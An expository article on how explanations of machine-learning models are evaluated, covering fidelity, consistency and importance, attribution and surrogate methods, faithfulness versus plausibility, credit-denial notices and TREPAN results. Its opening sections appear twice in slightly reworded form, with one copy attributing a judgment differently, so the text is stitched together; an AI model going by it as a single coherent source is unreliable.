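# Fidelity, consistency and degree of importance: how to evaluate explanations of machine-learning models

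## What explanations are and what the three criteria ask

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes why the model gave a particular output. The field of explainable AI has many methods for producing explanations, and two methods can give conflicting results for the same model and input. Researchers therefore need criteria for judging explanations, and three that they use are fidelity, consistency and degree of importance. An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does. Consistency has several meanings, one of which is that models that make similar predictions receive similar explanations. An explanation meets the degree of importance criterion if it shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

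A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan could write lending rules by hand, which anyone could read. It could also train a model, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records of past loans. The inputs are features, which are recorded facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a salaried job, have a letter from an employer on file, or own a home. The output is a score, the number the model gives for the prediction under study, which here is the probability of repayment. The bank lends to applicants who score above a chosen cut-off. A large neural network has millions of internal numbers, and someone who read them all would still be unlikely to learn why one applicant scored 0.9 and another 0.4.

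### Forms of explanation

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one score. For an applicant who has the job, the letter and the home and scores 0.9, the attribution might be 0.25 for the job, 0.25 for the letter and 0.3 for the home. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas researchers use to evaluate explanations, describes an attribution as a list with one entry per feature. Some methods allow negative entries for features that lowered the score, while others allow only zero or positive entries. Sorting the entries from largest to smallest ranks the features.

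A rationale is a subset of the features, listed without weights, that supposedly mattered. For the same applicant, it might be "the job and the home", which implies that the letter didn't matter, or not enough to mention.

Many tests of attributions and rationales involve removing a feature, as do many of the methods that produce these explanations. Lee (2022) compares this to covering part of a scan and watching whether a doctor's diagnosis changes. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so the evaluator has to replace the feature with a baseline, a value that stands for its absence. The obvious baseline for a yes-or-no feature is "no", but the pixels of a photograph have no obvious baseline. A perturbation is any deliberate change to an input made to see how the score responds.

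A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of the original. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example, an algorithm called TREPAN. It queries a trained neural network and uses the answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A tree for the bank's model might start with a question about the salaried job, followed on each branch by one about the home. Some surrogates imitate the whole model, while local surrogates imitate it only near a single input.

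A rule pairs a condition with a prediction, such as "if the applicant has a salaried job and owns a home, the model predicts repayment". It covers only the applicants who meet its condition. A set of rules that covers every applicant can serve as a surrogate.

The practical difference between these forms is whether the explanation makes its own predictions. A surrogate does, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with the original model's and count the disagreements. Subhash and colleagues point out that, because an attribution has no output to compare, evaluators commonly keep the features that the explanation picks out, reset the others to the baseline, and run the original model on the result. They also describe example-based explanations, which present representative cases from the data.

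### Why there is usually no answer key

An analyst can check the bank's model by comparing its predictions with borrowers' repayment records, but those records don't include the true reasons for the model's scores. In the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Christoph Molnar observes that people trained in machine learning expect a benchmark for everything, but real data offer none for explanations. He adds that simulated data can provide, at most, something close to a ground truth. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) give the underlying reason in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. A ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and anyone who had that knowledge would hardly need the explanation.

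Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not solve the problem. Suppose an attribution puts nearly all the weight on the employer's letter, and a loan officer finds this absurd. The explanation method may have misdescribed a sensible model, or it may have correctly described a model that learned something absurd. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person who looks only at the explanation cannot confidently tell these cases apart. I think most lenders would agree that wrongly trusting a plausible explanation is worse, because a plausible explanation from a faulty method can build trust in a faulty model.

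## What explanations are and what the three criteria ask

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output. The field of explainable AI has many methods for producing explanations, and two methods can give conflicting results for the same model and input. Researchers therefore need criteria for judging explanations, and three that they use are fidelity, consistency and degree of importance. An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does. Consistency has several senses, one of which is that models that make similar predictions receive similar explanations. Degree of importance is whether the explanation shows how much each part of the input affected the output.

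A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan could write lending rules by hand, which anyone could read. It could also train a model, using an algorithm that goes through records of past loans and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit what happened. The inputs, called features, are recorded facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a salaried job, have a letter from an employer on file, or own a home. The output is a score, the number the model gives for the prediction under study, which here is the probability of repayment. The bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off it has picked. A large neural network has millions of internal numbers, and someone who read them all would still be unlikely to learn why one applicant scored 0.9 and another 0.4.

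### Forms of explanation

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one score. For an applicant who has the job, the letter and the home, and who scores 0.9, the attribution might be 0.25 for the job, 0.25 for the letter and 0.3 for the home. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas researchers use to evaluate explanations, describes an attribution as a list with one entry per feature. Some methods allow negative entries for features that lowered the score, while others allow only zero and above. Sorting the entries from largest to smallest ranks the features.

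A rationale names a subset of the features as the ones that mattered, without weighting them. For the same applicant, the rationale might be "the job and the home", which implies that the letter did not matter, or not enough to mention.

Many tests of attributions and rationales, and many of the methods that produce them, involve removing a feature. Lee (2022) compares this to covering part of a scan and watching whether a doctor's diagnosis changes. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so the evaluator has to fill the gap with a baseline, a value that stands for the feature being absent. The obvious baseline for a yes-or-no feature is "no", but there is no obvious choice for the pixels of a photograph. A perturbation is any deliberate change to an input made to see how the score responds.

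A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original's outputs. Craven and Shavlik gave an early example, an algorithm called TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries a trained neural network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A tree for the bank's model might start with a question about the salaried job, followed on each branch by one about the home. Some surrogates imitate the whole model, while local surrogates imitate it only near a single input.

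A rule states a condition and what the model predicts when that condition is met, for example "if the applicant has a salaried job and owns a home, the model predicts repayment". A rule covers only the applicants who meet its condition, but a set of rules that covers every applicant can serve as a surrogate.

How an explanation can be evaluated depends on whether it makes predictions. A surrogate does, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with the original model's and count the disagreements. Subhash and colleagues point out that for an attribution, which makes no predictions, evaluators commonly keep the features it picks out, reset the others to the baseline, and run the original model on the result.

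### Why there is usually no answer key

An analyst can check the bank's model by comparing its predictions with the records of which borrowers repaid, but those records don't include the true reason behind the model's score. Christoph Molnar observes in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that people in machine learning expect a benchmark for everything, but that real data offer none for explanations. He adds that simulated data can provide something resembling a ground truth. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain why real data lack one in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. A ground truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the explanation.

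Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not solve the problem. Suppose an attribution puts nearly all the weight on the employer's letter, and a loan officer finds this absurd. The method may have misdescribed a sensible model, or it may have correctly described a model that learned something absurd. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart. They consider the opposite error more serious, in which a plausible explanation strengthens trust in a flawed model.

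A correct prediction does not guarantee that the explanation accompanying it is good. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) treats the two as independent in principle. For example, an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong prediction about an applicant. The paper also reports that more accurate models tended to allow better explanations in experiments, but this does not guarantee a good explanation in any one case. With no known correct explanation to compare against, evaluators check for properties that a good explanation should have.

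### From extracted rules to a general list

The properties in use today come from work on extracting rules from neural networks. At the end of the 1980s, Stephen Gallant devised a routine for turning a simple neural network into if-then rules, and a line of research followed. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) drew up the classification that the field adopted, including four criteria for the quality of the extracted rules. Zhou (2004) restates these criteria in *Rule Extraction*. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples in the same way. Evaluators measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and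 the conditions in each rule.

Zhou also found that accuracy and fidelity can conflict in this scheme. Suppose the network predicts default for an applicant who in fact repaid. The rules lose accuracy if they reproduce this mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Pushing fidelity to 100 per cent therefore makes the rules exactly as accurate as the network, even if they had been more accurate before. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Someone who wants a readable classifier, and uses a neural network only as a means to get one, should drop fidelity as a criterion. Someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy instead, and should even be wary of rules that outperform the network, because such rules cannot show how it works. Explaining a model is the second goal, so fidelity remains a criterion for evaluating explanations.

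*Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) extended the 1995 list of four properties and added degree of importance. Molnar restates this version, which has nine properties for individual explanations. The additions also include whether an explanation conveys the model's certainty and whether it flags an input unlike anything in the training data. The list names the properties and gives questions to ask about them, but it mostly doesn't provide tests, and Molnar cautions that it is unclear how to measure some of the properties correctly.

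### Fidelity and degree of importance

Molnar defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's prediction. An explanation with low fidelity is useless for explaining the model. Subhash and colleagues define fidelity more strictly, as the ability to capture the model's true decision-making process. They also call it "faithfulness", an interchangeable term that many papers prefer.

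The two definitions differ more than they seem to, because an imitation can match every output of a model while computing it differently. An evaluator can count how often the predictions agree, but a regulator or a rejected applicant probably wants to know whether the imitation reaches them by the same process as the model.

Molnar defines degree of importance as how well an explanation reflects the importance of features or of parts of the explanation. The textbook's example is a decision rule with several conditions, where the criterion asks whether a reader can tell which condition mattered most. The rule "salaried job and owns a home" does not show this, even if it is true of the model. One remedy is to state each feature's impact alongside the rule. *Advanced Linguistic Explanations of Classifier Decisions for Operators' Annotation Support* describes a system that does this in readable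 rules for human annotators, and uses the impact levels to cut each rule to at most three or four conditions.

Degree of importance is harder to separate from fidelity in an attribution, because the weights are the whole explanation. If they misstate how much each feature counts, the attribution fails on both criteria. This may be why some later schemes have no separate heading for degree of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues sort 41 groups of metrics under seven aims, including fidelity and consistency, and Subhash and colleagues reduce nearly everything they found to four properties. Neither list includes degree of importance by name.

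### The meanings of "consistency"

Molnar defines consistency as how similar the explanations are when two different kinds of model are trained on the same task, make similar predictions, and are explained by the same method. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues instead compared the classifications that two sets of rules produce. If the applicants with a salaried job are the same ones who have an employer's letter, a rule about the job and a rule about the letter will classify everyone alike, so they are consistent by the 1995 definition but not by Molnar's.

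Other authors use the word for other things again. Four meanings need separate names:

- Consistency across training runs: rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike.
- Cross-model consistency: models that share a task and predict alike receive like explanations.
- Explanation–prediction consistency: inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction.
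- Monotonicity: a feature's weight must not fall when someone changes the model to rely on that feature more. Some papers call this rule simply "consistency".

The third would fail at the bank if two applicants both received the explanation "owns a home" and the model predicted repayment for one and default for the other. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses "consistent" in another sense, calling a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them at once. This is a question of logic and involves no particular trained model. Stability, a related property, concerns similar inputs to a single model. Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity, so a reported "consistency score" means little without its formula.

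Molnar finds cross-model consistency "somewhat tricky" because two models can reach similar predictions from different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Faithful explanations of those models have to differ, and a method that made them look the same would obscure how the models differ. High cross-model consistency is therefore desirable only when the models rely on similar relationships, whereas fidelity is desirable either way.

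### Four small models

Four models small enough to work out by hand illustrate these distinctions. Each has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, which take the value 0 or 1 and have a baseline of 0. In the bank example, *a* is the salaried job, *b* the employer's letter and *c* the home. In the data, *a* always equals *b* because every applicant with a job brought a letter and nobody else did. max(*a*, *b*) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 if either feature does.

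| Model | Score | At (1, 1, 1) | At (1, 0, 1) | At (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 + 0.5·max(*a*, *b*) + 0.3*c* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 + 0.25*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.3*c* | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 + 0.5*a* + 0.3*c* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 + 0.5*b* + 0.3*c* | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Only four different inputs occur in the data, and all the models score them identically: 0.1 for an applicant with nothing, 0.4 for one with only a home, 0.6 for one with a job and a letter, and 0.9 for one with all three. The last two columns of the table show inputs that never occur. An applicant with a job and a home but no letter would score 0.9 under model C and 0.4 under model D, because C does not use the letter and D does not use the job. We can check explanations of these models against their formulas, which is not possible with real models.

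Knowing the formula still does not settle what the weights should be. One common method gives each feature its leave-one-out weight, the drop in score when that feature alone changes to its baseline. For model A at (1, 1, 1), the weights for *a*, *b* and *c* are (0, 0, 0.3). Another method gives the Shapley value, a feature's average effect on the score over all orders of adding the features to the baseline, which yields (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). Model A needs only one of *a* and *b*, and Robnik-Šikonja warns that methods which remove a single feature at a time miss this kind of either-or dependence. Both sets of weights are correct by their own definitions, but a loan officer who took the two zeros to mean that jobs and letters play no part in the score would be mistaken, since an applicant who lost both would drop from 0.9 to 0.4.

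## Deciding what an explanation claims about the model

To judge whether (0, 0, 0.3) or (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) has more fidelity to model A, an evaluator must first decide what the numbers mean, because fidelity is a form of accuracy and only a definite claim can be accurate. A weight of 0.25 for the letter could mean that the score would fall by 0.25 without the letter, that the letter gets 0.25 of the credit for the score, or only that the letter counts for less than the home. The reader can't tell which from the weights alone. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the same point about explanations in general, that the evidence a method extracts from a model has no meaning until someone interprets it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar view from the mathematics. Each attribution method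 defines importance through its own choices, such as what stands for an absent feature, so they think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct.

### Five readings of an explanation

Model A scores the applicant with a job, a letter and a home at 0.9, and the rationale given is "the job and the home". A reader could take this to mean either that the score depends on both features or that the two features are enough to produce it. An evaluator tests the first claim by resetting both features to the baseline. The score falls to 0.6, but the home accounts for the whole drop because the letter makes up for the missing job, so the claim is right about the home but wrong about the job. To test the second claim, the evaluator keeps both features and resets the letter. The score stays at 0.9, so this claim is correct.

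Weights can also be read as predictions of how the score will change. The weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) correctly predict that losing both the job and the letter lowers the score by 0.5, but they also predict a drop of 0.25 from losing the letter alone, which in fact leaves the score unchanged. The leave-one-out weights (0, 0, 0.3) are correct for every single loss but wrongly predict no change when the job and the letter are lost together. Which attribution is more accurate therefore depends on which changes the evaluator decides the weights should predict.

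A weaker reading uses only the order of the weights. The evaluator removes features from the highest ranked down and checks whether the score falls faster than when they are removed in other orders. Doubling every weight would ruin the predictions but not change the ranking.

On the most ambitious reading, "the job and the home" means that the model used those two features in the internal steps that produced 0.9. Changing the inputs and observing the scores cannot confirm this.

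### Why matching outputs cannot establish the mechanism

Suppose two programmers each implement model A. One program checks for a job first, adds 0.5 if it finds one, and reads the letter only if there is no job. The other checks for the letter first and reads the job only if there is no letter. The programs return the same score for all eight possible inputs, so testing applicants cannot distinguish them, unlike models C and D, which give different outputs for an applicant with a job and no letter. But for the applicant with all three features, "the job and the home" correctly describes only what the job-first program did, because the letter-first program never read the job.

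Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much research on fidelity nevertheless rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers use this assumption to reject methods that explain two identically behaving models differently. That is unsafe, because correct accounts of the two programs' steps have to differ even though the programs behave identically. Researchers also use the assumption to reject a surrogate whose predictions differ from the original model's, which is sound because a mismatch proves that the surrogate computes something else.

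Some attribution methods cannot describe mechanisms because they give identical attributions to models that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance. Such a method gives both programs the same weights. That suits a reader who wants to know how the score responds to the applicant's circumstances, but not an engineer who wants to know which line of code ran.

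Evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the model, and some of that evidence is weak. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the model's internal values. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, an evaluator has to intervene by setting an internal value by hand and observing the output.

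### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's main aim was to separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. For example, developers can train a second system on human-written explanations and have it write one for each of the first model's decisions. These explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to use in court, where a judge could mistake it for the model's actual reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

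They conclude from the distinction that evaluators measuring faithfulness should not ask people to rate the explanations. Evaluators also should not score explanations against human annotations of the right reasons, because the model may have used wrong ones. They also say that models whose designers call them inherently interpretable need the same tests as any other.

An explanation can help people do a task without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust predictions whose highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

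In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Researchers had often declared a method unfaithful after finding one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail this test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must misdescribe it somewhere. They propose grading how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of similar inputs, so that users can tell when it is faithful enough to rely on. They leave the measures for others to devise. Researchers still need to specify what they are grading. "The job and the home" scores perfectly as a claim about what is enough and badly as a claim about what is needed, and an average of the two scores would not show how well it does on either.

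### The story people read into an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, then described explanations that report the mechanism correctly but still mislead. Their example is a text classifier in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Researchers accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

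The selector can nevertheless determine the answer itself and encode it in the choice of which words to highlight. It might highlight the start of the text for one answer and the end for another, so that the predictor needs only the position of the highlight. Someone looking at the highlight would assume that the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On the IMDB dataset, where random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. On another dataset, the result for one system was barely above chance. They acknowledge that these results show that the pattern carries a usable signal, but not that the predictor uses it.

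A selector can also base its decision on one word but pass the predictor another that seems a more reasonable basis. In another of their examples, a film review mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed by the film's length. The selector classes the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classes the review as negative.

Drawing on social science, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who receive an explanation take in a causal chain and also attribute an intention to it. When people see highlighted words, they may assume that the system summarised the text before deciding, or that it gathered evidence for a decision it had already made. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if the causal chain is accurate and the system also behaves as people assume. The two-part classifier guarantees neither behaviour. Its selector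 may have decided before choosing the words, so the highlight need not be a neutral summary. The predictor nominally makes the decision afterwards, so the highlight is not evidence for an earlier decision.

Their remedy reverses the order. The model decides on the full text, and the selector then looks for a highlight on which the same model reaches the same decision. Readers can safely treat such a highlight as supporting evidence. The highlighted words are guaranteed to be enough for the model to reach that decision, but they don't explain how it did so from the full text. The letter-first program would pass this check with "the job and the home", since it returns 0.9 for those two features alone, even though it did not read the job when it scored the full application.

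### A fidelity test as three choices

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree that the requirement is incomplete and ask how existing tests fill the gaps. They consider attributions and rationales for single predictions. They construct a model with four features and three attributions, and show that three well-known tests each rank a different attribution first, so the choice of test partly determines which attribution is judged best.

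They describe a test as three choices:

- The comparison inputs are the altered versions of the original input that the model will score.
- The assessment rule determines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation method combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking their mean.

To test whether the job and the home are necessary, the evaluator resets both features and rates the explanation higher if the applicant's score drops a lot. To test whether they are sufficient, the evaluator resets the letter instead and rates the explanation higher if the score drops only a little. Each test uses a single comparison input, so no averaging is needed. A test of weights might reset many random sets of features and report the correlation, across sets, between the drop in the score and the sum of the weights of the reset features.

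Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form, preserving the way each one ranks explanations, and sorted them into three families.

| Family | What has to hold | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The weights predict or track changes in the score | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
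| Retained support and invariance | The identified features support a high score, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

A test of a feature ranking falls under dependence if it removes features in ranked order and under retained support if it restores them in that order, so rankings do not form a separate family.

### Whether behaviour and mechanism are rival concepts

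Tests of the same property can give different results for several reasons. They may measure one quantity imperfectly, like two thermometers that differ by a degree. They may reflect rival ideas of what the property is, as happens with fairness. Or they may make one general requirement precise in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this last reason best explains why the eight tests give different results.

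They reject the thermometer account because each rewritten test reproduces the original's rankings exactly, so the tests define different quantities rather than measuring one quantity with different errors. They reject the account based on rival ideas because all eight tests use the same standard of accuracy, which is whether a claim fits the model's scores at the original input and the comparison inputs. Only the content and scope of the claim vary. They also argue, without relying on the eight tests, that accuracy requires a definite claim and that attributions and rationales do not supply one, so the general requirement is incomplete until someone considers what the explanation is for.

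The appeal to a shared standard is weaker than it looks. Shanklin and colleagues admit a test to their scheme only if its assessment rule accesses the model through its scores, which excludes any test that examines internal steps. They do mention the rival view, on which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, but because of this exclusion their eight tests are not evidence against that view. Their definition of faithfulness also differs from the source they cite. They credit Jacovi and Goldberg with the idea that an explanation should accurately reflect the model's behaviour, but Jacovi and Goldberg wrote of its reasoning process.

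The argument from incompleteness is stronger. A rationale might also mean "the computation ran through these features", and whether that meaning matters can depend on the explanation's purpose. But an evaluator who chooses that meaning needs a different kind of evidence, because no choice of comparison inputs, assessment rule and aggregation would favour "the job and the home" for the job-first program and "the letter and the home" for the letter-first one. Shanklin and colleagues themselves hold that a conception of faithfulness determines which kinds of evidence count. By that criterion, fidelity to behaviour and fidelity to mechanism are different conceptions, and incomplete specification explains the disagreements among tests of behaviour. This is compatible with their own conclusion, which is limited to the kinds of explanation and test they studied.

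### The law on credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require these notices. Under the rule, whose text BankersOnline reproduces, a lender must state the principal reasons specifically. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

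According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The notice need not say how or why a factor counted, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

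Shanklin and colleagues read these provisions as requiring fidelity to the scoring model. The law's purposes support this reading. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which would not work if a lender could give an innocent reason instead of the real one. Congress also wanted the notices to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

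The notice requirement is still in force, although the rules around it have changed. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, one of them about decisions that use complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). A final rule of April 2026, effective 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, which summarises the changes, still lists adverse-action notification among Regulation B's topics. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October over three protections that the Bureau had eliminated or narrowed. Shanklin and colleagues find that neither the withdrawals nor the 2026 rule affected the provisions their analysis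 relies on.

### How one bank's researchers would choose the reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for selecting the principal reasons for declining a credit applicant. Nair, Feng and colleagues worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. Their model predicts default, so a high score counts against the applicant. The procedure compares the declined applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

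Nair and colleagues merge closely correlated features into single factors before dividing the difference, and this can change what a notice contains. They illustrate the procedure with simulated data on 50,000 customers and a model that declines anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.25. For one applicant, whose probability is 0.858, three of the four largest shares belong to measures of late payment. After merging, late payments form one factor with 76 per cent of the difference, and length of credit history has 30 per cent. Small negative shares for other factors bring the total back to 100 per cent.

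Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to a fidelity test. Each comparison input replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values. For each group, the assessment pairs the improvement in the score with the fraction of the notice's factors that the group contains, and the aggregation is the correlation between the two. Among notices of equal length, the test ranks highest exactly those that the bank's procedure would select. Shanklin and colleagues then examine two of the choices involved, the reference applicant and the treatment of joint effects, and leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for later work.

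There are good grounds for choosing a reference applicant near the approval cut-off. The notice explains why the bank declined someone, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but the one in their illustration sits at the 75th percentile of every predictor and has a default probability of only 0.016. Another applicant in the illustration narrowly missed approval, with a default probability of 0.294. The procedure works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. On that scale, this applicant was 0.22 from the cut-off and 3.24 from the reference, so the predictors' shares divide up a difference more than fourteen times as large as the gap that kept the applicant from approval.

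The official interpretation supports a reference near the cut-off but does not require one. It describes a method that compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. It also accepts comparison with the average of all applicants, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The main reason to choose the nearer reference is therefore the purpose of the notice.

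*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that shares can add up exactly to the difference between two applicants without showing that the reference was appropriate. The shares may also leave it unclear what the notice should name. For example, a large share for a merged factor covering revolving credit does not distinguish a high balance from a low limit.

It is harder to decide how an explanation should treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit (high utilisation) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting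 either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any weight, just as the job and the letter both got zero in model A. The official interpretation is little help, because a notice does not have to report amounts. Its example methods also compare applicants' scores on each factor, but factors that work only in combination have no separate scores.

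Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference tied to the approval standard but does not settle how to treat joint effects. They want evaluators to report and justify each choice behind a test so that others can challenge it. A bank that used this procedure would have to say which approved applicant served as the reference and why. If the notice omitted an applicant's misreported utilisation, the bank would also have to justify to that applicant its decision to split joint effects.

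## Comparing a simplified model's predictions with the original's

A surrogate is easier to test than a credit notice because it makes its own predictions. An evaluator chooses a set of inputs, runs the surrogate and the original model on each one, and measures how well their outputs agree. Dembinsky and colleagues cite 34 works that use some form of this test.

### Agreement on labels and on scores

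When the outputs are labels, such as "lend" and "refuse", the evaluator can count agreements. Zhou writes the fidelity and accuracy of extracted rules over a test set as follows:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(R(*x*) ≠ N(*x*))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(R(*x*) ≠ h(*x*))

R(*x*) is the rules' label for the input *x*, N(*x*) is the network's label, and h(*x*) is the correct one.

When the outputs are scores, evaluators often use R², the coefficient of determination. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, apply it to surrogates in this form:

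R² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *m*)²

Here *f*(*x*) is the original's score, *g*(*x*) is the surrogate's, and *m* is the original's average score over the inputs. An R² of 1 means the scores match exactly. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving every input the score *m*, and a negative value means it does worse.

### When the original model is wrong

Zhou found that fidelity can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the network labels 90 of 100 test applicants correctly. Rules that match all its labels have 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. Rules that correct four of its ten mistakes and match its other labels have 96 per cent fidelity and 94 per cent accuracy. By Zhou's argument, a bank planning to replace the network should prefer the more accurate rules, while an auditor studying it should prefer those with higher fidelity. Zhou had faced this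 choice with an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another.

The same conflict arises with scores. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself reached 0.87 against the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so it would have served someone who wanted a simple way to predict costs better than the surrogate.

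### The TREPAN experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested their tree-building algorithm, TREPAN, on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA region (promoters and protein-coding regions), and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They measured accuracy and fidelity on test examples and limited each tree to 15 questions. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

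| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions per tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

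The TREPAN trees have fewer questions, but each question can combine several conditions, for example "are at least two of these three conditions true?" Measured by the number of conditions, the TREPAN trees were larger than the C4.5 trees on every task except protein coding.

The promoter result shows why accuracy cannot substitute for fidelity. The tree was only 3 points less accurate than the network, yet it disagreed with the network on 14.3 per cent of the examples. Because there are only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The tree was therefore right where the network was wrong on roughly 6 per cent of the examples, and wrong where the network was right on roughly 9 per cent.

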